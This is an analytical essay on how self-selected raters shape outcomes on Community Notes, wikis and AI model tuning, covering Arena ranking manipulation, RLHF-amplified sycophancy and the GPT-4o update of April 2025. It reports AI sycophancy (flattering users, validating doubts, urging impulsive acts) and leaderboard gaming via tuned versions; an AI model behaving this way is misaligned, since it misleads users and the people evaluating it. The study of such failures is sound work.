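The best evidence comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X that began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Members write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other members rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. The company publishes the notes, the ratings and the code, so researchers can study how much members contribute, what opinions they hold and how much power they have, all in the same community.

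About 1.4 million people had written or rated a note by June 2026, according to the updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). Around 605,000 people take part each month, but only about 40,000 of them write notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) measures how unevenly members share the writing. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 184 million ratings, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) has newer figures on rating.

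| Activity | Most active members | Their share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating notes | Top 1% of raters | 23.1% | *Two Fault Lines* |
| Rating notes | Top 10% of raters | 61.5% | *Two Fault Lines* |
| Rating notes, 2021–2025 | Top 20% of raters | About 80% | Nudo and colleagues |
| Writing notes, to July 2025 | Top 10% of authors | 58% | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
| Writing notes that X displayed, since 2024 | Top 1% of authors | 36% | Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues |

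*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) counted 227,702 authors and 1,614,743 notes, an average of about seven each. If the most active tenth wrote 58% of the notes, they would average about 41 each and everyone else about three.

Recruiting more members doesn't necessarily reduce the busiest members' share of the activity. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) finds that activity on Reddit is more concentrated in larger forums. In a small forum, 40% of users might write 60% of the comments, while in a large one 20% or fewer often do. Nudo and colleagues tracked inequality on Community Notes with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one person does nearly everything. For ratings, it rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023, then was 0.79 in each of the next two years.

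The people who write notes change over time. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that only 46% of those who wrote notes in the first half of 2023 were still writing them a year later, and 29% two years later. These figures cover all note writers, though, and the most prolific may stay much longer.

### Whether busy raters think differently

Political loyalty affects whom members choose to check. According to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found that Birdwatch members were more likely to write negative notes on posts by people from the other political side, and to rate that side's notes as unhelpful.

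Partisan members can still be right about the posts they flag. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 tweets that Birdwatch members had flagged as misleading, and for 86% of them, at least one fact-checker agreed. Requiring only one to agree made the test lenient. It also covered only flagged tweets, so it can't show whether members leave their own side's errors unflagged.

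Those findings concern members in general. To see whether the busiest raters differ from the rest, Nudo and colleagues took 218,382 notes on posts by accounts that other researchers had labelled Republican or Democratic. They counted each rating as favouring one party. If someone rates a note as helpful when it calls a Republican's post misleading, for example, that counts for the Democrats. For each person with at least 30 ratings,

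leaning = (ratings favouring Republicans − ratings favouring Democrats) / all ratings

Each rater's score runs from −1 to 1. Someone with 30 ratings on the Republican side and 10 on the Democratic side scores 20/40, or 0.5. The average was −0.08, a slight Democratic lean, but the most active tenth of raters leaned clearly toward the Republicans. They were also more sharply divided into two camps than the least active tenth. The distance between the centres of the two camps, divided by the typical spread within each, was 4.17 for the most active tenth and 2.80 for the least active.

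Part of that difference may come from measurement. A score based on 30 ratings is much less precise than one based on 3,000, so the camps would look less distinct among less active people even if everyone's politics were equally firm. But this imprecision wouldn't explain the busiest raters' shift toward the Republicans.

The score also counts every rating as political. Someone who reads 40 accurate notes on Democrats' posts and rates them all helpful scores 1, the most Republican score possible, even though they might have been just as fair to notes on Republicans' posts. Nudo and colleagues describe the score as a proxy for bias rather than a direct measure. Their results are good evidence that busy raters behave differently, partly because they return to the same targets. As people rate more, the number of accounts whose posts they deal with levels off at about 430, compared with 970 if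 they chose at random.

### Whether a few raters change what the public sees

Nudo and colleagues also tested the busiest raters' influence by deleting their ratings and rerunning X's published code. Without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly displayed notes (3%) were no longer displayed, and another 7,768 notes were no longer classed as unhelpful. The researchers then removed 10,000 raters, about 0.8% of the total. Of the notes classed as unhelpful before or after this removal, only 69% were classed that way both times.

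Ten people out of 1.3 million affected 3% of displayed notes, but this doesn't show that they overruled anyone. X won't consider displaying a note until it has at least five ratings, so a note with exactly five would fail if any one of them were removed, whatever the rater's politics. The ten may have rated notes just as other members would have. Removing an equal number of ratings from randomly chosen members would show how much of the effect comes from the busiest raters' opinions and how much from the number of their ratings, but Nudo and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

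A determined minority may find it easier to block a note than to get one displayed, because display requires broad agreement. In *Community notes are vulnerable to rater bias and manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's method on simulated ratings and found that if 5% to 20% of raters acted in bad faith, they could keep helpful notes of their choice from appearing. This shows what an organised group could do, but members who are merely active and partisan may never coordinate like this.

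### Administrators and newcomers on wikis

Some members of a wiki, a website that its readers can edit, have formal power over others. The sociologist Robert Michels, who studied European political parties in the early twentieth century, proposed an "iron law of oligarchy" for voluntary organisations. He argued that as these organisations grow, a small group takes over the positions of authority and begins to pursue interests that differ from the members'.

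Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on wikis hosted by Wikia, many of them about games and television shows. From 76,473 wikis, they took the 1% with the most contributors and dropped those with faulty data, which left 683 wikis and 33 million edits up to April 2010. They followed each wiki week by week, allowing for its age and how busy it was.

All the results pointed toward oligarchy. When the number of contributors doubled, the odds that a wiki would appoint a new administrator in a given week fell by about 14%. As wikis grew, administrators also did more of the editing on policy pages and undid more edits by experienced members. Shaw and Hill counted members as experienced if at least five of their edits had never been undone and no more than a quarter of their edits had been undone overall.

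Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, kept attracting contributors until 2010 but added no administrators after late 2005. Its administrators continued to undo experienced members' edits, though less often over time.

The evidence that power became concentrated is stronger than the evidence that leaders used it against members. On a typical wiki, growth changed administrators' policy editing and the number of edits they undid by only fractions of an edit per week. An administrator may undo an experienced member's edit because it is wrong. Shaw and Hill note that a small leadership need not be a problem if it represents the members' interests. Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009), an earlier study of how Wikipedia developed one of its main policies, found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there.

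Established members can also affect a community by discouraging newcomers. The number of active editors on Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues asked whether newcomers had become worse or Wikipedia had become harder on them. Volunteers judged the first edits of newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 without knowing the dates of the edits. From 2006 on, the share of newcomers who were at least trying to help stayed at around 80%.

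Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Newcomers whose work was undone were less likely to stay, even after the researchers allowed for how much they had edited and when they joined. The study is observational, so it can't rule out every other cause.

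Established Wikipedia editors had built software to cope with heavy vandalism, and it made rejection quick and impersonal. By 2010, editors used such tools about 40% of the time when they undid a well-meaning newcomer's work. When newcomers asked about a rejected edit on the article's discussion page, editors who had undone it by hand replied more than half the time, while those who had used Huggle, a program for judging edits quickly, replied 7% of the time.

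The rules also became harder to change. Wikipedia accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. Later, the number of proposals shrank and it accepted about 7.5% of them. Newer editors were more likely than established ones to have their changes to existing policies undone. Established editors thus had a large say in both the rules and who stayed, though most were probably trying to protect the encyclopedia.

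Volunteers who rate AI models usually lack this kind of power. Visitors to Arena, for example, can't delete one another's votes or send one another warnings. The closest parallel is a project like OpenAssistant, where volunteers grade one another's work and low grades could drive away people who write in an unfamiliar style. Elsewhere, only the company that runs the site or trains the model can ban raters or discard their votes.

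### How few votes can move a ranking

Someone may be able to change a public ranking without being an active member for long. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated that an attacker could change Chatbot Arena's ranking with roughly a thousand votes. They tested this in an offline simulation of the site, and the estimate holds only if the site has no bot protection or other defences.

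The real site already had some defences, including bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. Huang and colleagues worked with its developers to add more, such as requiring users to log in, and calculated that these would make an attack much more expensive. The figure of a thousand votes therefore applies to an unprotected ranking and doesn't show how many votes it would take to change Arena's ranking today.

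A thousand votes could change a model's rank on Arena, even though the site has collected 82 million, because rank depends on the gap to the next model, which can be small. The votes are blind, so fans of a style are more likely than fans of a company to change a rank without planning to.

### What active members can claim

A strong defence of the most active members is that they do the work. The top 1% of Community Notes authors write more than a third of the notes the public now sees. Halfaker and colleagues criticise Wikipedia but accept that volunteer projects need an inner circle of committed people to manage them. Even partisanship can be useful. Martel, a researcher who studied Birdwatch, calls it "a good incentive for people to fact-check content", according to MIT Sloan.

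This defence works better for writing notes than for rating pictures. Each new note corrects another post. A new rating is useful because it covers another picture, but it still reflects the same person's taste.

Active members can also argue that people who care more should count for more. Suppose a change would make a chatbot 3 points better for each of 40 users and 1 point worse for each of the other 60. A majority vote would reject the change, although the gains total 120 points and the losses only 60. Many people would think the change reasonable, especially if the 40 rely on the chatbot every day.

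Even if stronger preferences deserve more weight, the number of ratings someone submits is a poor measure of strength. People rate a lot because they have free time, enjoy rating or, at Midjourney, want the daily prize. Someone who rates 2,000 pictures in a day doesn't necessarily care 200 times as much about the next model as someone who rates ten. A better measure is what people will give up for a preference, such as a subscription they would otherwise keep. This measure still favours people who can afford to pay, and it leaves out those who cancel without explaining why.

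### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a conflict of this kind in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT without warning, including GPT-4o, which many users liked for its warm manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost at once. Some people had built their work around a particular model. Others felt a personal loss, including a user whose post crediting GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression received 10,000 upvotes.

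GPT-5 came out on a Thursday, and by Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back. Altman said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people relied on. He also promised higher usage limits for GPT-5's slower "reasoning" mode and a label showing which model was answering.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier brought the model back because "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who are paying subscribers, asked for more time to move their work to other models and said they preferred GPT-4o's style. According to the company, this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities, gave more help with creative ideas and offered more ways to adjust the chatbot's manner. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

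The announcement set off new protests. TechRadar's *‘Time to cancel’* quotes one Reddit user who wanted to start petitions again, because "We brought 4o back last time", and another who planned to cancel a subscription. OpenAI had given two weeks' notice this time, but Platformer had argued in August that users deserved several months.

A loud minority may have steered ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The best-known complaint, a Reddit post, got one upvote for every 70,000 of them. Upvotes on one post can't measure the whole protest, since many unhappy users never visit Reddit, but they don't show wide support either. Platformer's columnist found GPT-4o's writing formulaic, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model in April 2025 because it flattered users. Yet the preferences of the people who complained influenced two later models that everyone else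 would use.

On the other reading, OpenAI rightly listened to people with a strong stake and then overruled them. Bringing back GPT-4o as an option took nothing away from people who preferred GPT-5, though OpenAI had to pay to keep both running. Much of the protest was also about how suddenly OpenAI had removed the model. A person can reasonably ask for time to finish a project without claiming to know what other users want from the next model. When OpenAI decided that too few people were using GPT-4o, it announced the model's retirement despite the protesters' objections.

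The events up to February fit the second reading better. The protesters spoke far more than other users, and some clearly wanted something different from what OpenAI had planned. The protesters won a delay of about six months, but this wasn't capture, because OpenAI kept the power to decide.

The influence of GPT-4o's fans on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is harder to judge. Controls for warmth and enthusiasm let them have the tone they want without affecting other users. A warmer default would change the chatbot for everybody, including the many users who never open the settings. OpenAI announced both a better personality and more customisation, but did not say how much the protest changed the default.

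The 0.1% figure can't show what most users wanted, because it counts only people who kept choosing GPT-4o after OpenAI had moved everyone else to a newer model. Some of the others may have preferred GPT-4o's manner but not enough to change a setting. OpenAI could have learned more by showing unlabelled answers in the old and new styles to a random sample of users, including those who had never complained or pressed a feedback button.

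## Whether self-selection or approval itself spoils chatbots

Ratings from a random sample of users would have shown OpenAI which style most people liked, but not whether a chatbot should adopt it. According to the third view, nearly everyone enjoys being agreed with, so a model tuned on anybody's approval tends toward sycophancy, agreeing with users or praising them when it should correct them or express doubt.

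A developer can reduce flattery by recruiting different raters if enthusiasts reward it more than other people do. But if everyone rewards it equally, replacing Arena's voters with a perfectly representative sample of the public would cost more and produce the same flattering chatbot.

### The case against approval

Study participants often rate agreeable chatbots higher. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who talked with a deliberately objective assistant gave it average scores of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline assistant.

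*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that a choice between two answers reduces a complicated judgment to a single click, which preserves only what is easiest to notice, such as whether the answer agrees with the user. The paper therefore concludes: "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem".

A slight preference for agreement among raters can become a strong one in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised version of training,

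new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(β × r)

Here r is the answer's score from the reward model, and β is how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untuned chatbot agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, its score under the Bradley–Terry formula is 0.41 higher. At a β of 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.41, or about 1.5, and the chatbot agrees 39% of the time. At a β of 10, training multiplies them by about 58, and the chatbot agrees 96% of the time.

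| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Chatbot agrees after weak training (β = 1) | Chatbot agrees after strong training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 96% |
| 55% | 34% | 76% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 45% | 26% | 5% |

The most important factor is whether more than half of raters prefer agreement. If a better sample lowered that share from 60% to 55%, the chatbot would still be sycophantic, but if it lowered the share from 55% to 45%, training would reduce the problem. The claim that sampling can't help is therefore true only if most of the target population, not just most enthusiasts, prefer agreement when they are wrong.

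Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Agreement with the mistake rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others.

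These reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that approval always rewards agreement. Even so, a chatbot was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

People also seem to like flattery only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, average satisfaction and trust were higher for the baseline assistant than for two deliberately sycophantic versions or the objective one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares replies that range from critical to extremely flattering. Participants generally found the chatbot warmest at the middle level, where it was supportive but kept its analysis balanced. In most conditions, they found open flattery less warm.

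Approval from hired raters can mislead a developer too. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found users' signals, such as thumbs-up reactions, too noisy to be the main reward, so they relied on trained annotators instead. A reward model predicted that people would prefer the twelfth version more than 70% of the time, but people engaged with it less, and it used far too many emoji.

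Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic when the same people write the prompts and rate the answers, but they didn't test this. They reason that someone whose question contains a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that repeats it, while another rater might know better.

If they are right, the arrangement that Cai and Li consider a strength of user feedback is also a weakness. Voting sites, feedback buttons, and even a random sample of users rating their own conversations would all encourage sycophancy.

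### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval spoiling a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, the model whose fans later campaigned for its return. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, at the same time, changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

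A new reward based on user feedback can reverse which answer training favors, even if nobody's ratings change. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 1 point higher than an agreeing answer, while user feedback scores the agreeing answer 2 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, the correction leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2.

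The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

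These events support the third view in one respect. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to some users and comparing them with the rest, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the group that tried it. However, OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, which depend on who responds, and partly by usage, which covers everyone in the test. It didn't disclose which of these measures favored the update.

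OpenAI also didn't reveal who had rated the responses, how many people had done so, or what their conversations were about. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a tiny, unusual fraction could have supplied plenty of ratings. If people who wanted comfort pressed thumbs-up more often than people who wanted help with a spreadsheet, the new reward would have trained the model to comfort everyone. Outsiders could not distinguish this selection bias from a preference for flattery shared by all users.

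It is also unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a version trained without those ratings.

Most of OpenAI's planned remedies were based on the idea that momentary approval caused the problem. The company promised to test for sycophancy, block releases over personality problems, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The last remedy may not be enough. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because hearts were linked to users coming back, but the chatbot they tuned still began saying goodbye for no reason.

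As one remedy, OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give feedback before a release. This would bring in more self-selected raters. Volunteers who looked for faults could be as useful as the expert testers were, but simply counting how many volunteers liked the model could repeat the original mistake.

### Hired raters, volunteers and a five-country panel

If approval itself spoils chatbots, hired raters should reward agreement as much as volunteers do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three datasets of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, hired crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. In Chatbot Arena, volunteers voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, paid raters in five countries chose among four answers.

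The Meta researchers first separated warranted agreement from sycophancy, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. An AI grader looked for claims in each user's message and judged whether they were valid. It then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The grader matched the majority view of three researchers in 92% of 299 test cases.

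Their main measure, a margin, is how often the more agreeable answer was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (hired crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
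| Community Alignment (five-country panel) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Hired crowdworkers, who weren't self-selected, leaned toward agreement as much as Arena's volunteers did, so self-selection can't be the only cause. The panel's margin was much smaller, partly because the answers it compared were equally agreeable in seven cases out of ten. But ties don't explain all of the difference, because if the panel had favoured the more agreeable answer in 59% of the remaining cases, its margin would have been about 5 points instead of 1.5.

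The overall margins also mix warranted agreement with sycophancy, so the next table separates some of the cases by the kind of claim the user made.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
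| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since it appears where the user is right. It is most worrying for invalid moral claims, where Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that agreed with the user, crowdworkers favoured them slightly, and the panel slightly preferred answers that didn't. Arena's margin in favour of agreement also rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did, while the crowdworkers' margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

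The three groups did different tasks, so this is weaker evidence against volunteers than it seems. The crowdworkers were told to choose the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. Arena's visitors voted for what they liked. The panel's members took part in a study of people's values, which may have encouraged them to think harder about moral claims.

The questions and answers differed as well. Each group discussed its own mix of topics, so even claims in the same row of the table may have little in common. Arena usually shows answers from two different models, and the more agreeable answer may win because it comes from the better model. For Community Alignment, one model wrote all four answers, with instructions to reflect diverse values.

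Some of the figures may also be imprecise. The researchers reported results for any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on 100 comparisons would typically be off by about seven points. Arena's +23.4 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between +3.4 and −2.3 could be.

The comparison suggests that neither self-selection nor approval alone explains the problem. Crowdworkers rewarded agreement without being enthusiasts, and the panel shows that a large set of human choices can show almost no preference for agreement. We don't know whether the panel differed because of its members, their instructions or the answers they saw. To find out, someone would have to give Arena's voters and the panel the same pairs of answers with the same instructions.

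Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed people's choices without training a chatbot on them, so the margins don't show how sycophantic each dataset would make a model. They also trained a small model using an AI judge instead of human raters. They picked 20 attractive values that they expected to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another AI model write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

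The resulting models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite value. The effect is small, and the values were selected to produce one, but it shows that some of the pressure to agree can remain after a developer removes people from the process.

A chatbot can also become more agreeable after training. Researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

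The test used invented users, so it doesn't show how often profiles cause sycophancy in practice. Still, the result makes sycophancy in a finished product weak evidence about the people who rated the model, because the user's profile may be the cause.

### What Arena's voters reward

People reward other things besides agreement. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for them without deciding in advance what they were. Their program converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers, subtracted one list from the other, and learned which differences recurred. An AI model then described each difference in words, and the researchers calculated how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

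On Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect, and avoiding sexual content lowered it by 14. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as programming problems, so these figures describe votes where taste could matter most.

The volunteers who rated answers on Arena and Reddit often had different preferences from the recruited raters in the other datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, but raters in PRISM, a study of values in many countries, disliked it more than any other trait. If approval worked the same way in everyone, the groups should at least have agreed on whether these traits made an answer better or worse.

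Volunteers weren't always the ones who wanted pleasant answers, though. Reddit's users preferred answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms. Community Alignment's panel disliked such answers, and an optimistic answer that left out criticism gained 12 points with them. So although this panel showed almost no preference for agreement in the Meta comparison, it did prefer optimism, which a chatbot could also overdo.

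The dislike of refusals probably reflects both who votes and what approval measures. A person who asks Arena for something toxic wants to receive it, so their vote against a refusal is sincere, but most people would never have asked. Crowdworkers in HH-RLHF had the opposite preference, and an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request lost 14 points.

Movva and colleagues undid much of the damage by reversing a small number of votes. They first trained a reward model on Arena's votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a set of questions with known best answers. On the safety questions, it chose correctly only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs in which one answer most clearly refused and the other was unsafe. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the other questions hardly changed.

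The researchers summarise this as a 37% gain, meaning 37 percentage points. The corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. But the experiment is evidence against the claim that more or better preference data can't help, since the data came from the same voters and the researchers changed only the worst votes. The drawback of this remedy is that it overrules the voters instead of learning from them.

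The same correction would change Arena's ranking. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Choosing the version that Arena likes

A developer can end up with a model that suits Arena's visitors without training on their votes, by entering several versions and releasing whichever scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined 2 million battles, found that Meta tested 27 unnamed versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Counting Arena's separate ranking for images brings the total to 43.

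Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking. LMArena disputed most of their criticisms in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Criticism | Operators' reply |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few large companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for |
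| Choosing the best of ten versions could add about 100 points | That figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores; the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes would remove it |
| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069 | The margins of error overlapped |
| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data | Open models of all kinds made up 40.9% |
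| Training on Arena data could more than double a model's win rate | The test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, not Arena's voters |
| Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles | The site shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them |

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed another 29.7% of the data to models that people can download but that aren't fully open-source. Together with the fully open-source models, they account for 38.6%, close to the operators' figure. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may privately test several versions, which suggests its earlier policy hadn't made this clear.

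The operators have the stronger argument about luck. If 27 identical models each had a typical error of 10 points, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high, and new votes would soon lower its score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is also inconsistent about the size of the effect, as it elsewhere reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena agreed that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model collected 2,000 new votes.

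New votes won't remove a lead that comes from voters' taste, such as a preference for one version's jokes and headings. LMArena argues that private testing is good because it helps developers find their best models, which is true if the best model is the one that Arena's visitors prefer.

The experiment on training data shows how specific such gains can be. The researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. The model beat a Llama model on 23.5% of Arena-Hard's prompts when none of the data came from Arena, and on 49.9% when 70% did. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena is right that Arena-Hard's results aren't Arena votes, but the prompts came from Arena's visitors, and the model got better at answering them without gaining general knowledge.

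An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta had optimised it for conversation, and it wasn't the version Meta released. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, changed its policies and added the public version to the site.

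The public version was in 32nd place by April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder warned against reading too much into the rank because many models had almost the same score.

Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch text, which Willison also quotes, attributed the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models, but that Meta never mentioned the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

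The fall from second to 32nd place suggests that tuning a model for approval can gain many votes on Arena, but it doesn't show whose approval Meta had won. If the experimental version appealed mainly to enthusiasts, other people would have ranked it lower. They would have ranked it just as high if it pleased everyone in the moment, even if it was the worse assistant. Nobody published a comparison of the two versions by a random sample of users.

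### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Both explanations assume that a rating reflects something the rater wants. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions even when they have no opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers in two sets of ratings of AI.

Researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had scored two almost identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. In 136 of these, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the two exchanges were exactly the same. The researchers judged that 25 of these 44 involved no real preference, and that in another 14 the person had made up a preference on the spot. These proportions describe only ratings already known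 to be inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings fail to reflect a preference the person already had.

Unlike random errors, these may not cancel out in a large dataset. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also don't know whether leaving these people out would produce a better model.

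Age, politics and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a panel that matched the public on all three would give about as many ratings that reflect no stable preference as any other group. The third view is right that better sampling wouldn't help here, but the cause is indifference rather than a love of flattery. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they expect the problem to be worst for questions about values.

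Self-selection may even be an advantage in this respect. LaunchCast's listeners were least likely to rate songs they felt neutral about, and an Arena visitor with no preference can leave without voting, while a hired rater has to choose something. A developer who replaces volunteers with a representative panel will gain the moderate opinions that volunteers leave out, but also answers from people who have no opinion. Showing some pairs twice would help distinguish the two, because people with a mild preference should repeat their choice more often than people who are guessing.

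## Whether retraining makes the distortion grow

Developers tune a model repeatedly, so raters in later rounds judge outputs that earlier ratings helped shape. A small bias toward one style might fade as raters tire of it, or grow until the model produces little else. Researchers studied this problem first in recommender systems, which choose the songs, videos or products a site shows each user, and later in image generators and chatbots. A recommender learns from clicks, but users can't easily click on anything it hasn't shown them.

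### Recommenders that learn from their own choices

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated a site with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each user picked one item per round, based on how much they expected to like it and how high the recommender had ranked it. Under the paper's formula, an item in tenth place had to look about six times as appealing as the item in first place to be picked.

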